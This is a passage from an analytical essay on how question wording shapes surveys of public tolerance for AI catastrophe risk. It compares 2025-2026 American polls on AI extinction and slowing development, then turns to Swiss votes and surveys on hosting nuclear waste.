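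Tolerated probability is by definition measured against a stated benefit, but the benefit can affect answers in two ways, which makes them hard to interpret. A respondent who reads that AI will cure diseases may reasonably tolerate a higher probability of catastrophe because they would get more in return. They may also come to feel that AI is safer, and answer a question about a 5% risk as though the risk were lower. Asking respondents how likely they think a catastrophe is, both before and after they read about the benefit, would help separate these effects.

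British researchers studied a bargain of this kind in the 2000s, when the government was reconsidering nuclear power. More people would accept new nuclear power stations if they helped to tackle climate change than supported them outright. The researchers called this "reluctant acceptance", because most of those people still disliked nuclear power and preferred renewable energy. Climate change is a legitimate reason to accept nuclear power, so people who changed their answer when reminded of it may not have been responding only to the wording. But the question also presented nuclear power as the alternative to a disaster, so people may have chosen it as the lesser evil without finding it acceptable.

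Comparisons add less information. Corner and Pidgeon tested them with geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for example by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere or building machines that absorb carbon dioxide. They randomly assigned British participants to read descriptions that did or did not liken these technologies to natural processes, such as volcanic eruptions and trees taking up carbon dioxide. Support was higher among those who read the natural comparisons. The technology and its dangers were the same in both descriptions, so this is much closer to a true framing effect. Comparing AI to electricity and comparing it to nuclear weapons would presumably have opposite effects.

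A question can also present a harm as something people do or as something they fail to prevent. In 1990 Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine that a child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease. A vaccine would prevent the disease but might kill the child, and participants gave the highest risk of death from the vaccine that they would accept. Many would accept only a risk much lower than 10 in 10,000, even though any risk below that figure would improve the child's chance of survival.

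Ritov and Baron's question is close to asking how much risk from AI people would tolerate if AI could protect humanity from other dangers. Suppose those dangers carry a 2% chance of extinction, and AI would remove them but bring a risk of its own. Someone who counts only survival should tolerate an AI risk of up to 2%, while someone who judges as Ritov and Baron's participants did might stop at 1%. Stopping at 1% isn't clearly a mistake, because many people believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

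Survey designers can influence which option looks like the act. AI companies are already building more powerful systems, so "Should we take this risk?" makes development the act, while "Should governments step in to stop it?" makes the pause the act. A 1941 experiment suggests that this could affect people's answers. When Donald Rugg asked Americans whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, 62% said no, but only 46% of those asked whether it should forbid them said yes. Klein and colleagues found a significant difference between the "allow" and "forbid" wordings in 35 of their 36 samples. Polls on whether to "allow" or "forbid" superintelligence could therefore find different levels of opposition.

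### Headlines and campaign messages about AI

Several experiments have varied what people read about AI, though none asked what probability of catastrophe they would tolerate. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest test of warnings about extinction. Its three experiments, run in 2024, randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

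The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The increase on a ten-point scale was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, and found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but in the larger third experiment they rated it 0.11 points higher. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

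A quarter of a point is a small effect for five alarming headlines. Not all of it is a framing effect, because news that prominent scientists fear extinction is itself evidence of risk. The ratings also don't show whether readers would tolerate less risk than before.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs and children ranked highest overall, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

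Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organizations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, concluded that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their ranking can help a campaigner who has room for one message, but it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Respondents had to choose a least compelling message in every set, so one theme had to finish last even if all six were effective. The test had no control group, so it can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. A single message can also lower a whole theme's score. For example, one message about an AI therapist accounted for much of the mental health theme's low score.

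A low ranking also doesn't mean that people would tolerate extinction more readily than unemployment. They may think extinction is unlikely or feel unable to prevent it, and either would make a petition seem pointless. The first explanation fits Hoes and Gilardi's result, since their participants also thought that immediate harms were more likely.

### Rivalry with China and the choice of regulator

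Supporters of rapid AI development often argue that if one country slows down, a rival will win. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested versions of this argument on 2,000 Americans. All participants read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. A quarter read nothing more. The others also read a call to stay ahead of China, a warning that the race could cause a catastrophic war, or a similar warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about developing AI for the good of the world. *Appendix B* of their 2019 report *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* gives the full wording and results.

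| Additional text | Agree: invest more in military AI | Disagree: invest more | Agree: work hard to cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| Danger of war | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Danger, with hope for the world | 50% | 13% | 51% |

Each group had about 500 people, so differences of three points in agreement could easily be due to chance. The call to stay ahead of China did not even raise support for military investment. The warning about war increased opposition to military investment from 14% to 20%. That difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to chance, but it is only one of many comparisons in the table.

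The experiment does not show that rivalry has no effect on what people will tolerate, because even the group with no additional text had already read about an arms race with China. It only compares different ways of discussing the rivalry. Both policy statements also mentioned a drawback (a worse arms race in one, lost American advantages in the other), which may have affected answers more than the paragraph above them. A better test for tolerated probability would be to ask some people what risk they would accept for faster medical progress, and ask others the same question after telling them that China will go ahead anyway.

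The identity of the regulator might matter too, since tolerating a risk in HSE's sense depends on confidence that someone is controlling it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, conducted in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, each person made nine choices between proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one added to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

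People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. Having governments instead of firms write the rules, or applying the rules internationally, made about a quarter as much difference. The 12-point figure understates the preference for safety because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, so the aim could not affect those choices. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

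The preference for safety appeared in all three areas of use and in every country, though in China it was not statistically significant. Views on who should regulate varied more. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments, those in Brazil slightly preferred firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. A survey question that names a government regulator may therefore reassure Germans more than Brazilians.

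These policies differ in substance, so preferences between them are not framing effects. The preferences also don't show how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. "Safety" had no number attached, and a respondent who chose it might have been thinking of biased hiring software or of autonomous weapons. To estimate a tolerated probability, researchers would need to include stated risks and benefits in the packages and measure how much benefit makes up for each increase in risk.

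### When framing effects shrink

Some framing errors disappear once people see the whole choice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Most people (73%) made both choices, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every case. When another 86 people saw the combined options, all chose the better one.

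Showing people the total risk from a series of AI releases could remove the same kind of inconsistency. But combining the money choices worked so well because one option was plainly better, and few people would say that either option is plainly better when medical progress comes with a chance of extinction.

Framing effects also shrink when people hear the other side. In experiments that the political scientist James Druckman reported in 2004, some participants also read the opposite description of a problem, or discussed it with people who had read a different version. Framing effects were much smaller in those groups and often vanished. Real political arguments usually have at least two sides, so a one-sided survey question probably exaggerates how easily wording would sway people in a long public debate. But Druckman and Dennis Chong later found that opposing arguments do not always cancel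 out. When people hear a strong argument and a weak one, the strong one tends to persuade them, and an argument can be strong because it is vivid or familiar, whether or not it is correct.

People with firm opinions also usually change their answers less. Zhang and Dafoe's messages may have had so little effect partly because Americans had already made up their minds about China. Far fewer had made up their minds about advanced AI. When asked about building machines that could do almost every job better than people, 41% of the same sample either neither supported nor opposed it or did not know. AI has become much more prominent since then, and opinions about it have probably hardened.

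If so, newer surveys should show smaller framing effects, but they won't necessarily measure tolerated probability any better. Someone who wants AI stopped whatever the odds will give the same answer under every wording, as will someone who wants it built whatever the odds. Their answers are consistent but don't identify a probability at which they would change their minds.

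## Opinion polls on AI and human survival

Three American polls in 2026 about AI and the end of humanity produced very different figures. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of voters polled by the magazine The Argument thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 63% of adults polled in mid-September by Public First, a London firm working for the news outlet Politico, said advanced AI carried at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of people were concerned about a threat to human survival.

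These figures nearly tripled over a summer, but the pollsters were asking about different things, so the rise doesn't show that fear of extinction grew that much.

| Poll | Sample | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
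| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |

Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand can be very concerned about it, just as people insure their homes against fires they don't expect. The same person would answer in The Argument's poll that extinction is not likely. The answer "moderate risk" in Politico's poll is harder to interpret, because a respondent could use it for a 1% chance of something terrible or for a 30% chance.

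Politico's question could also have given several different headline figures. The share who see a risk is 17% if we count only "almost certain", 37% if we add "significant", 63% if we add "moderate" and 78% if we include everyone who saw at least some risk. The 37% isn't far from The Argument's 27%, and differences in the sample and the wording could explain the gap.

The share of people who say they are "concerned" also varies with the question format. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans in the spring to tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% ticked "cautious" and only 47% ticked "concerned". People who fear for humanity's survival because of AI are presumably also concerned about advances in AI. But people choosing from a list probably pick the words that fit them best, whereas Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose a degree of concern. Mild unease is closer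 to "somewhat concerned" than to "not so concerned". Some people may also have become more worried in the six months between the polls.

### Too fast, slow down, pause or stop

More pollsters have asked about the pace of AI development than about extinction. Media organizations commissioned many of these polls, including Politico's and one that Balara (2025) described for Fox News in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, jointly run a polling centre and paid for its July survey, according to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the centre's September results. Other pollsters include Quinnipiac University and the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, which published *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

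The Future of Life Institute commissioned the survey in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It has more of a stake in the answers because it called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

| Poll | Sample | Choice offered, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support it |
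| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop carefully to manage risks, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly, at about the right pace, or not sure | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right, 16% not sure |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | AI is "good enough", so pause to reduce risks, or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
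| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, about a quarter about right |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Four options for what AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Pew and AP-NORC asked people to judge the current pace of AI development, while the other four asked what should happen next. Someone may think that AI is developing too fast and still oppose a slowdown in their own country because they expect other countries to continue.

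Whether a poll offers a middle option also matters. Fox News gave voters only "careful" and "rapid", so anyone content with the present pace had to choose one of them, and "careful" is easier to agree with. Quinnipiac offered "slow down" as an option between stopping and carrying on, and it was the most common answer. Politico did not offer that option, and many of the 48% who wanted a pause would probably have chosen it if they could. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, similarly reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

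Politico included a reason in each option, which makes the answers harder to interpret. To choose the pause, a respondent also had to accept the claim that AI is already good enough. No option fitted someone who wants better AI for medicine but fears the next models, and about a fifth of the sample chose neither.

Bryson Gillette asked people to rate each approach separately, so they could support approaches that conflict. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. These add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents supported both. These respondents may have supported any approach more cautious than what companies do now.

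Before answering, those respondents had also read about AI. One passage described "superhuman AI" that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, and said many researchers think it could follow human-level AI within months or even weeks. It mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks. They then rated six possible benefits as reasons to develop it and six risks as reasons not to.

Among respondents, 66% said the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, 65% said the same of the concentration of power in whoever creates it, and 61% said the same of the transformation of human society and values. Extinction would end society and its values altogether, so we might expect a much larger gap between it and the other reasons. The small gap looks like another case of scope insensitivity, although respondents may also have thought the smaller harms more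 likely.

Another 23% called extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some may have meant that extinction wouldn't happen, but the other five risks had almost the same share of "bad" answers (22% to 24%). I suspect some people misread the scale and meant that the risk itself was bad.

### One ban with different alternatives

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters and changed the alternatives to a policy within that one sample (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). One policy was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe. Another required companies to take safety and security measures, including guardrails against bioweapons and loss of human control. The third was no regulation, which left users solely responsible for illegal activity.

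| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was standards. These results are consistent, because someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would give both answers. The difference isn't a framing effect, because the questions offered different choices. But a campaigner could truthfully report that voters want to ban more powerful AI by 63% to 17%, and an opponent could truthfully report that they reject a ban by 66% to 21%.

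Voters' views of local data centres followed the same pattern. Support for an identically worded ban on them was 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI-specific rules, and 38% when it was data centres with guardrails.

The institute concluded that most voters prefer safeguards to either extreme. That fits the answers, but the institute wrote the options and described the standards favorably, naming the dangers they would prevent. The standards might have won by less if the description had mentioned paperwork, delays or companies evading the rules.

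### When caution has a price

Many questions let people choose safety without giving up anything they value. In *Trump and AI*, a September 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, 76% prioritized safety and 12% innovation. Few people oppose safety, so this result is weak evidence of how much they would give up for it.

Quinnipiac did include a drawback in its question. Respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development" by 86% to 9%. However, 77% of the same respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, so most of them saw slower development as a benefit. To test how much people would give up for safety, a question has to name a drawback that they would mind.

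Many Americans do mind falling behind other countries. When Politico's pollsters asked about it directly, 43% would accept falling behind for the sake of safety and 37% would take the risk in order to lead. The margin was far narrower than the 80% to 20% in the Fox News poll, which also mentioned rivalry. The Fox question connected China only with the rapid option, so a voter could choose careful development and assume that the United States would stay ahead anyway, an assumption that Politico's question ruled out.

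Wording may not explain the whole difference, since the polls were taken nine months apart and used different samples. AP-NORC's results point the same way, though. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. People rated each goal separately, and the large gap suggests that control matters more to most of them. But it doesn't show which goal they would choose if they had to pick one, and in the Politico poll, which required a choice, the public was nearly evenly split.

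### What people have in mind when they hear "AI"

Answers about AI also depend on which AI the respondent has in mind. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, with funding from the university's research foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute for Research. The survey described AI with examples such as self-driving cars, photo apps that recognize faces and music recommendations.

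About 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong "regardless of the potential benefits", and about half disagreed. 36% agreed with an opposing statement, that it would be irresponsible not to create AI given the benefits, and 34% disagreed.

These respondents were much friendlier to AI than Bryson Gillette's had been a week earlier. In that survey, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until developers can confirm that it is safe and controllable. Someone could hold both views, since a person can welcome AI that recommends music and oppose AI that outwits governments. Bryson Gillette's respondents were also less cautious about AI at the level of human experts, and 56% gave one of those two answers.

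The statement that AI is wrong whatever its benefits doesn't measure how many people would tolerate no risk at all, because it includes no probability. A person may agree with it for religious reasons or because AI takes people's work, and a person who disagrees with it isn't committed to accepting any particular level of risk.

### Which results hold up

Support for halting AI is especially sensitive to how the question is set up:

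| Policy and alternative | Support |
|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, against mandatory standards (AI Policy Institute) | 21% |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 30% |
| Pause, against continuing for the benefits (Politico) | 48% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, against no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 63% |
| Immediate pause until safety is proven, rated separately (Bryson Gillette) | Just under two-thirds |
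| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control, agree or disagree (AI Policy Institute) | 82% |

The policies differ somewhat. AI smarter than humans is further away than AI more powerful than today's, so a ban on it may seem less disruptive. People also tend to agree with statements in polls, which probably raised the 82%. Even so, support for a policy of "not until it is safe" can appear to be a fifth of the public or four fifths. One of these numbers alone can't establish whether Americans want to stop developing more advanced AI.

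The preference for caution over speed is much more consistent. More people chose caution whether the alternative was a faster pace, medical and economic benefits, or a lead over China. The margin was 56 percentage points in AP-NORC's question, 17 in Politico's choice between pausing and continuing, and 6 when caution meant falling behind China. Voters from both parties also shared this preference. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 44% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue.

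Support for regulation also remains high when the wording changes. The AI Policy Institute asked eight questions about federal oversight, some of which included a competing policy, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute favours regulation, but all of its figures are lower than the 86% support for independent standards in the university poll.

It is less clear how many people think extinction will probably happen. A majority does not appear to, judging by either The Argument's 27% or Politico's 37% for a significant risk or worse. Headlines about a terrified majority depend on counting people who see a moderate risk or are somewhat concerned.

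### Before and after the September warnings

The September 2026 polls came after Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic had spread widely and Dario Amodei had then called on American AI companies to slow down together, with support from Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Politico's pollsters began work within days. About half of their respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

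Questions repeated over time suggest that this had only a small effect on opinion. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed (53% said more harm in September). The share who think AI is moving too fast was 63% in Pew's February poll and 64% in AP-NORC's at the end of September. In between, an Economist/YouGov poll found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The difference between pollsters was therefore larger than any change from February to September.

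The match between Pew's and AP-NORC's results could hide a change in opinion. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll gave an opinion, and the shares for "about right" and "too slowly" were larger than Pew's. Perhaps unsure people choose those answers when they have to choose, or perhaps opinion shifted and the difference in answer options offset the shift.

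Attitudes towards AI were already worsening before September. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Fox News found in December 2025 that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years.

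YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. If people were responding only to evidence about the technology, we would expect both groups to move. Part of the increase among liberals may be a reaction to President Trump, who has promoted AI and dismissed warnings about extinction, rather than a result of learning more about the risk.

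The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the best evidence on whether individuals keep the same opinions, because the same 1,241 people answered in both February–March and June–July. The share who said that government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, which could be chance, but opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, which is too large a change to be chance.

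Individual answers changed a good deal even though the totals were stable. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Some people may have had no settled view and formed one while answering, which researchers call a constructed preference. But the correlation was only 0.66 for how often people used AI, a question that doesn't usually require them to form an opinion. Imprecise answer scales and real changes in people's lives probably explain some of the change in both.

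### Likely extinction, low priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. Jain reported that 25% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not name it as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both.

About 7% of the people who expect extinction made AI a top issue (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes both figures rough, but expecting extinction seems to have had very little to do with making AI a priority. Most of the voters who named AI were presumably thinking about jobs, children or something else.

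The title of Jain's article attributes this to voters not caring. But respondents could choose only two issues, and someone who can't afford the rent may choose prices and health care while still caring a great deal about AI. Voters may also see no point in prioritizing AI if no candidate offers to act on it. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. And some people may expect extinction only in the distant future.

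None of these explanations fully resolves the puzzle. People who really expected AI to kill their children would surely be less relaxed, so some of the 27% who said "likely" were probably expressing gloom about AI more than a belief they would act on. Jain and colleagues suggest that the danger is still theoretical to voters, and that opinion could change quickly once people see effects in their own lives. The jump in opposition to local data centres is consistent with this.

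### Why wanting a slowdown doesn't reveal a limit

People who say that AI should slow down are often taken to be saying that the risk is higher than they will tolerate. A simple model of the choice shows why this doesn't follow. Let p be the chance of catastrophe that a person expects at the present pace, and q the chance they expect at a slower one. Let c be the cost of the delay, measured as a fraction of how bad the catastrophe would be. Someone who weighs these up will support slowing down if

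p − q > c

This condition doesn't depend on the highest p that the person would tolerate. Suppose someone expects a 1% risk at the present pace and would tolerate up to 5% for the benefits of AI. They think that slowing down would halve the risk, and that the delay would be 0.1% as bad as the catastrophe. Slowing down would then remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, while the delay would be as bad as adding 0.1 points. They therefore support slowing down, even though the present risk is well below their limit. Similarly, airline passengers who are willing to fly may still prefer to wait while a mechanic checks the engine.

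Someone who expects a 20% risk of catastrophe and would tolerate only 1% may still oppose slowing AI development in their own country if they think a more reckless country would take the lead and the risk would stay at 20%. A pollster would count this person as a supporter of rapid development.

People also have reasons for wanting AI to slow down that have nothing to do with catastrophe. About eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's poll wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority. A truck driver who fears being replaced by a self-driving truck can want AI to slow down even if he thinks the chance of extinction is zero.

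Questions about a pause "until safety is proven" seem to come closer to specifying a limit on risk, because they include a condition for resuming development, but they don't define how safe is safe enough. One supporter may want the chance of extinction to be below one in a billion, while another may accept one in a hundred. Both give the same answer, though the risks they would tolerate differ by a factor of ten million. To learn which of them is typical, a pollster would have to ask about a specific probability instead of "safety".

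### Using AI without consenting to the risk

Most heavy users of AI think government should regulate it more, so we can't take use as approval of how companies develop it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 34% of adults had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. Of these heavy users, 63% said that government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 6% said it had done too much. Among people who hadn't used AI at all, 71% said too little. Heavy users also opposed new data centres in their area by 60% to 17%.

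Consent also requires a way to refuse, and giving up AI doesn't provide one because it would barely change a person's risk of extinction. Human extinction would also kill people who don't use AI, and about a fifth of adults in the same survey had not used it in the past month.

HSE counts a risk as tolerated only if people are confident that it is being controlled, and polls offer some evidence about that confidence. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% trusted them a lot. Some people may rely on government instead, but most think it has done too little. Many Americans who use AI every day may therefore be putting up with its risks without tolerating them in HSE's sense, and nobody has asked them to consent.

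## Referendums, siting offers and citizens' panels

No population has voted on a risk of human extinction, but communities have voted on nuclear reactors and nuclear waste. Those votes could stop a project, so voters had more reason to think hard than people filling in an online questionnaire. Residents around the Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen answered a survey about a waste site and then voted on it several times, and the survey results predicted the votes poorly.

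### An offer of money in Wolfenschiessen

In spring 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents about a proposed nuclear waste store under Mount Wellenberg, beside their village. Frey and Jegen describe the design in *Motivation Crowding Theory* (2000). Interviewers first asked people whether they would permit the store in their community. They then repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate all its residents. The offer was 2,500 Swiss francs (CHF) per person per year for 117 respondents, CHF 5,000 for 102 and CHF 7,500 for 86.

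Without compensation, 50.8% agreed, 44.9% were opposed and 4.3% did not mind. With compensation, only 24.6% agreed. The size of the offer made no significant difference, although the sums were large. The median household in the survey earned CHF 5,250 a month, so the highest offer would have given a couple almost three months of median income every year.

If people only weighed costs against benefits, adding money to the same project could not halve its support. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explained the drop as "crowding out", meaning that many residents had agreed out of civic duty, since the waste has to go somewhere, and the payment weakened that motive by making acceptance a transaction. The rival explanation is that residents took parliament's offer of thousands of francs a year as a sign that the project was dangerous.

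If residents refused because they resented the payment, their view of the danger may not have changed. If they read the payment as a warning, they came to think harm was more likely, and refusing was a sensible response to new information. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Respondents also all answered the unpaid question first, so some may have taken the second question as the start of a negotiation and refused the first offer hoping for a higher one.

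Other studies mostly agree that money is a weak way to win support, though they don't all find that it backfires:

- In a second Swiss sample of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4% when compensation was on offer, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). That is about half the drop in the first sample.
- Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and found that yearly payments did not significantly reduce opposition. Willingness to accept the site depended on how serious people thought the risk to future generations was, and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to manage it.
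- In Pennsylvania, a developer offered jobs, cash and guaranteed house prices to any township that would take radioactive waste, and none volunteered. Frey and Jegen report that tripling the cash made 509 township supervisors 11 percentage points less willing to support the project, after adjusting for the public support they expected the money to bring.
- Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, ran a large randomized experiment in Germany. Payments to individuals lowered acceptance of new lines, while payments to the community made no difference. Simora and colleagues suggest both crowding out and the warning effect as possible reasons.

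Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022), in *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, were more hopeful. In a randomized choice experiment, they found that combining a local referendum with economic incentives could overcome local resistance to a repository. The referendum may be the important part, because a payment that a community can vote down is less like a bribe than one that a parliament has already decided on.

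### When the village voted

In 1994 the village of Wolfenschiessen, the canton of Nidwalden and the national waste cooperative, Nagra, signed an agreement that would give the village CHF 3.5 million a year for 40 years, according to the political chronicle *Année Politique Suisse*. The canton's electricity company would also get free power worth about the same. Village voters approved the agreement that June. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* reports that 63% voted to host the company that would build and run the waste store. A year later, 55.3% of those voting in the village backed the store itself, on a turnout of 89.5%.

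Going by the survey, the compensated project should have lost by about three to one. One likely reason for the difference is that the money went to the municipality and nobody received it as personal income. That fits the German finding that only individual payments put people off. The payment was also smaller than the lowest offer in the survey, at about CHF 1,750 for each of the village's roughly 2,000 residents, and the village had negotiated its own terms. The survey is decent evidence that people dislike a certain kind of offer, but not that compensation as such destroys support.

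The store also needed a mining concession from the canton, and opponents had secured the canton's voters the right to decide on it. In June 1995 about 52% voted no. *Technical safety vs. public involvement?* (2010), a case study of the dispute, reports that opposition exceeded 60% in two neighbouring municipalities, Dallenwil and Oberdorf, and in the cantonal capital. The neighbouring resort of Engelberg had no vote because it belongs to another canton.

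Nagra and the cantonal government then revised the plan to make the waste retrievable, add long-term monitoring, ask permission only for an exploratory tunnel, and extend compensation to every municipality in the canton and to Engelberg. In 2002, 57.5% of the canton's voters rejected the new plan, though 55.6% of the village's voters backed it. In Dallenwil, which had been added to the compensation offer, 62.9% voted against. In a 2007 survey of 532 residents, only 6% of those who had voted no in 1995 said they had voted yes in 2002, and 3% said they had switched the other way. People tend to remember their past votes as consistent, so the true figures were probably somewhat higher.

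The same project therefore had majority support twice and majority opposition twice, depending on where officials drew the boundary. Dallenwil's residents would have lived with the construction traffic and felt close to the risk, but Nagra had negotiated mainly with the neighbouring municipality. Many people also took the second vote as an affront because they had already said no. Their reaction is understandable, since being able to repeat a vote until it passes favours the developer.

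Swiss law has since removed the cantonal veto. In 2022 Nagra chose a different region, Nördlich Lägern near Zurich, for the country's nuclear waste, and Swissinfo's *Will nuclear waste ever be as welcome in Switzerland* describes residents voicing their discontent at an information meeting. Nagra's *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?* reports that in a later survey, 66% of people across the country, and 68% in the chosen region, said they would accept a repository where they live. In the same survey, 71% approved of compensating the host region as long as the reward was not excessive, according to gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*.

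Nagra, which wants to build the repository, commissioned that survey. A larger problem is that nobody can check the results against a local vote, as they could with the Wolfenschiessen survey. A resident of Nördlich Lägern who says they would "accept" the repository may just mean that they expect it to be built anyway.

### Ignace and South Bruce

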